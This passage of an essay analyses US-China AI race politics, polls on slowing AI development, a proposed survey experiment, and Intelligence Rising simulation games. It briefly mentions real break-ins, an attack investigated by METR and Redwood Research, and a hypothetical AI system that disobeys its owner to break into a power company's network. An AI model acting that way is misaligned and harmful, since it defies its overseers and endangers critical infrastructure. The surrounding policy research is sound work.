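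The charge of advertising fits the facts poorly. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after the essay, and Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits, had investigated the Hugging Face attack, so officials who distrusted Amodei did not have to take his word for it. Distrust probably made the warning easier to reject, but if it had been the main obstacle, governments could have imposed rules that the companies did not control, as Ansari wanted to do. Johnson gave China, not the companies' motives, as his reason for refusing to hurry.

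None of this shows how Beijing would respond if the United States slowed down. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. A pause would be a much more convincing signal than Amodei's essay, because the United States would be giving up something valuable before asking China to do the same. But it would also use up part of the lead, and Chinese leaders might see it as a trick or weakness, as Sakharov believed Stalin would have seen an American halt in 1950.

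## What surveys and simulation games show

The politicians who rejected a slowdown in September spoke with voters and rivals listening. Surveys and simulation games avoid part of this problem, because respondents answer privately and players can race without endangering anyone. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries about AI and its military uses. Before the survey began, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less willing to let armed forces use it. The survey found that they were more willing.

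### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human involvement. Questions about perceived risk covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. Separate questions covered AI's benefits, so a respondent could rate AI as both very useful and very dangerous.

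With the other attitudes held constant, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI. Someone at the top of the risk scale would be about 0.6 points more supportive than someone at the bottom. Perceived benefits had a much stronger association, at 0.45 points of support per point, or 2.7 points across the whole scale. Each extra point of readiness to use military force was associated with 0.17 points more support. The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to accept even that.

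Jungherr and colleagues suggest that a security dilemma may explain the result. Some people may fear AI because they think it is powerful, expect other states to build military AI, and conclude that their own army needs it too. Alternatively, people who know a lot about AI, or think it important, may see both more danger and more use in it. The researchers questioned people only once and did not vary the information they gave them, so the survey cannot separate these explanations or show that fear causes support.

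Other answers in the survey give the security explanation mixed support. People with little confidence in international rules were less supportive of military AI, though they should have been more supportive if people wanted it because the world seemed lawless. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive, which fits the explanation. But trust in China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. Perceived risk and support might also rise together simply because some respondents give high ratings to almost anything.

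Supporting military AI is also different from wanting to race. A person can approve of AI that reads satellite images and still want a treaty to limit frontier systems. The survey does show that people who think AI is dangerous do not necessarily oppose their own side's use of it.

### The experiment that is needed

In a study published in 2019, GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about an arms race between the United States and China. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most of the messages had little effect on readers' views. The exception was a warning about the risks of such a race. Among people who read it, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27 per cent lower. They were also more likely to see military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives.

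This result counts against the idea that talk of danger always makes people want to race. But the message described the race itself as the danger, while people who see a demonstration of a powerful system, such as Mythos, have to decide for themselves what the danger is. The study also predates ChatGPT, so its respondents had seen much less of what AI can do.

More recent experiments of this kind are hard to find. A good one would give each respondent a short news report about an AI system that breaks into a power company's network, following its owner's orders in half the reports and disobeying them in the other half. The report would either not mention China, describe a Chinese laboratory as a year behind American laboratories, or describe it as level with them. Respondents would then say whether they supported a one-year pause on training larger systems. The pause would bind only American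 companies for half the respondents, and would also cover Chinese companies, with inspections, for the rest.

If 500 people read each of these 12 versions, researchers could measure the difference in support between the two kinds of pause to within about 2.5 percentage points. They could also measure how much more an AI system's disobedience changes support for one kind of pause than for the other, to within about five points. If the argument about unilateral disarmament is right, a close Chinese rival should reduce support for the American pause much more than for the joint one. If a disobedient system raised support for both pauses even when China was level with the United States, visible loss of control would be a stronger argument for restraint than the events of September suggest.

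Existing survey questions could provide part of the measure. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) averages answers to three statements about slowing AI development, including one supporting "government regulation that slows down AI development". A second scale measures support for banning advanced AI, and two of its three statements specify a global ban. The statements about slowing do not mention other countries. A new experiment would have to present the same limit with and without global scope, or researchers could not tell whether people were reacting to how strict the limit was or to which countries it covered.

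### What Americans told pollsters

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 per cent of Republicans also said it was developing too fast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

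When a survey asks about goals one at a time, respondents don't have to choose between them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which respondents generally wanted AI development slowed, though very few wanted it stopped. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both goals could be met if China slowed down too, or if the United States gave up only part of its lead, but many respondents may not have noticed the tension.

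When pollsters ask people to choose between caution and speed in AI development, people tend to choose caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Axios Harris poll offered a similar choice earlier that year without naming a rival. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77 per cent in that poll wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 per cent wanted speed.

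The two results are so close that naming China seems to have made little difference. The comparison is rough, because the Axios Harris question was about businesses making mistakes and the Fox question was about risks to the country. The Fox question also made caution easy to choose, since "careful" sounds sensible and voters did not have to accept that China might get ahead.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) offers better evidence because its question included the possibility that China would take the lead. In April, a majority of American voters still preferred stricter AI rules. A poll reported in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) also found more support for guardrails than for the view that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned that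 poll, had an interest in the result because it is a coalition of creative organisations that wants protection from AI.

Other surveys find more support for American leadership. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent of American adults considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, and 22 per cent thought it mattered little or not at all. Among Republicans, 54 per cent thought it important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. RAND asked people to rate the importance of American dominance in AI from 0 to 10, and its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. People can hold that view and still choose safety over leadership when the two conflict, as most of Change Research's respondents did.

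In the Pew survey, three times as many Americans said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was, although many were unsure. According to the disarmament argument, this mistaken belief should make them want to speed up, but most Americans in the autumn polls wanted the opposite.

Small differences between polls mean little, because wording can change the result by several points. In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause, YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported pausing some AI development, depending on how it framed the question. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Rethink Priorities framed a similar question slightly differently and estimated support at 51 per cent.

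None of the questions described here offered a pause that would also bind China. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of likely voters, notes that pollsters have rarely tested opinions on AI oversight against its trade-offs. A joint pause should be more popular than one that lets China take the lead, at least with people who believe China would comply. People who expect China to cheat may see no difference.

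### What kind of danger people see

Polls also give some idea of what people conclude from AI's visible power. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October 2026, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The hacking question could cover either criminals using AI or an AI system acting alone, so it does not separate misuse from loss of control. In the CBS News survey, which does separate them, most people worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but even more worried that people would use them to harm others.

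Both fears are common, but fear of misuse is more common, and it gives voters less reason to want their own country's AI labs to slow down.

These polls also cannot show whether the summer's break-ins changed anyone's mind, because pollsters asked different questions before and after them. Fox News did repeat one question and found that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. That rise came before both Mythos and the break-ins.

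### Why officials may not follow the public

Trump and Johnson cited China when they rejected a slowdown, although most voters seemed willing to accept some risk of falling behind. Citing China may sway Washington much more than the rest of the country. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

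One reason may be that voters were not rewarding either party for caution. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31 per cent approved of how Trump was handling AI, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. Democrats led Republicans by just two points on the issue. A Republican president also depends on Republican voters, who care more than Democrats about leading the world in AI. And officials, unlike poll respondents who choose caution, would be blamed if China gained a dangerous advantage.

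A poll of voters cannot show whether officials privately fear AI more than they fear China. Giving an anonymous version of the experiment described above to a few hundred defence and foreign ministry staff would be much more informative. It might show that many officials would support a joint pause but assume their colleagues would not. Even so, officials may act differently in a crisis from how they answer a questionnaire.

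### How Intelligence Rising works

Simulation games come a little closer to that situation. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without knowing the others' choices. A government might fund a company, hack a laboratory or propose a treaty, and teams can keep their moves secret.

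A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice, and tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power. The teams move towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players. Players included students and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Nearly half of the 43 games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and eight entirely online.

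### Races through companies, and the rare agreements

In most games the two governments raced each other indirectly, by funding companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own governments. In a large minority of games the governments competed directly, which often required taking over a company.

Many races ended in violence. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. The losing side feared that the winner's AI would end its independence. Katzke and Futerman describe this danger of preventive war. Players seemed more alarmed by growing cyber power than by growing armies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because teams could develop cyber power in secret but built up armies in the open.

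Players also became more worried about catastrophe as AI advanced. They tended to discuss privacy, bias and disinformation in the early turns and the most severe dangers later. But when a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator almost always offered it the chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team ever did, even though many of the players already took AI risk seriously.

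Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with strong research capacity chose to cheat. Treaties negotiated in a hurry at the end were especially weak and often broke down, with cyberattacks or fighting in the closing minutes.

In the games that went best, players recognised the danger early and built trust over several simulated years before they negotiated a treaty with strong verification. The treaties that worked often also promised that each government would keep its independence and political system, whoever built the most advanced AI first. This promise made a rival's success less frightening, but players struggled to write one that the winning state could not break.

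Pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI also often prevented a catastrophe. Players were sometimes willing to stop before building a system that nobody had yet, but they were never willing to delay one they were ready to use. In almost every game at least one team argued for safety, but that alone was not enough. Early safety measures could have disappointing results, because players sometimes moved on to other goals and neglected safety in later turns.

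### What role-play can and cannot reveal

Simulation games can reveal moves that a simple model leaves out. In the worked game, players can only race or hold, but in Intelligence Rising they could also steal the leader's system on the last turn. They did so often enough that a team with poor security could lose years of progress. This is a good reason to include measures against theft in Amodei's plan to slow down while ahead.

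The games don't show how likely any of this is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on the memories of three people who designed the game, ran it and then wrote about it, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Their "most games" is therefore an impression, not a count. A facilitator who expected a race could also have helped cause one through rulings on what players could do.

The rules also favour racing. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, although real progress later came closer to the game's pace than they had foreseen. They gave each team its own victory conditions, and every game had a final turn. A player who cheats on the final turn has no future cooperation to lose. Real governments do not know which year will be the last before superintelligence, and in the RAND model of repeated choices, that uncertainty can help keep both sides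 cautious.

Most players were also young, educated Europeans and North Americans. The Chinese leaders they played were at least as careful about AI safety as the American ones, which shows how such people imagine the Chinese government but is little evidence of what it would do. Players also knew that nobody would die if they rolled badly, which may have made them bolder than a president would be.

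Even an exact count of three lasting treaties in 43 games would not mean that the United States and China had a 7 per cent chance of reaching one, because nobody drew the players or the rules from a sample of real crises. Researchers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. For example, half the groups could play with inspectors who always catch a cheat and the other half with no inspectors. The difference in the number of lasting treaties would show how much verification matters to these players. Repeating the comparison with serving officials would make it more relevant to governments.
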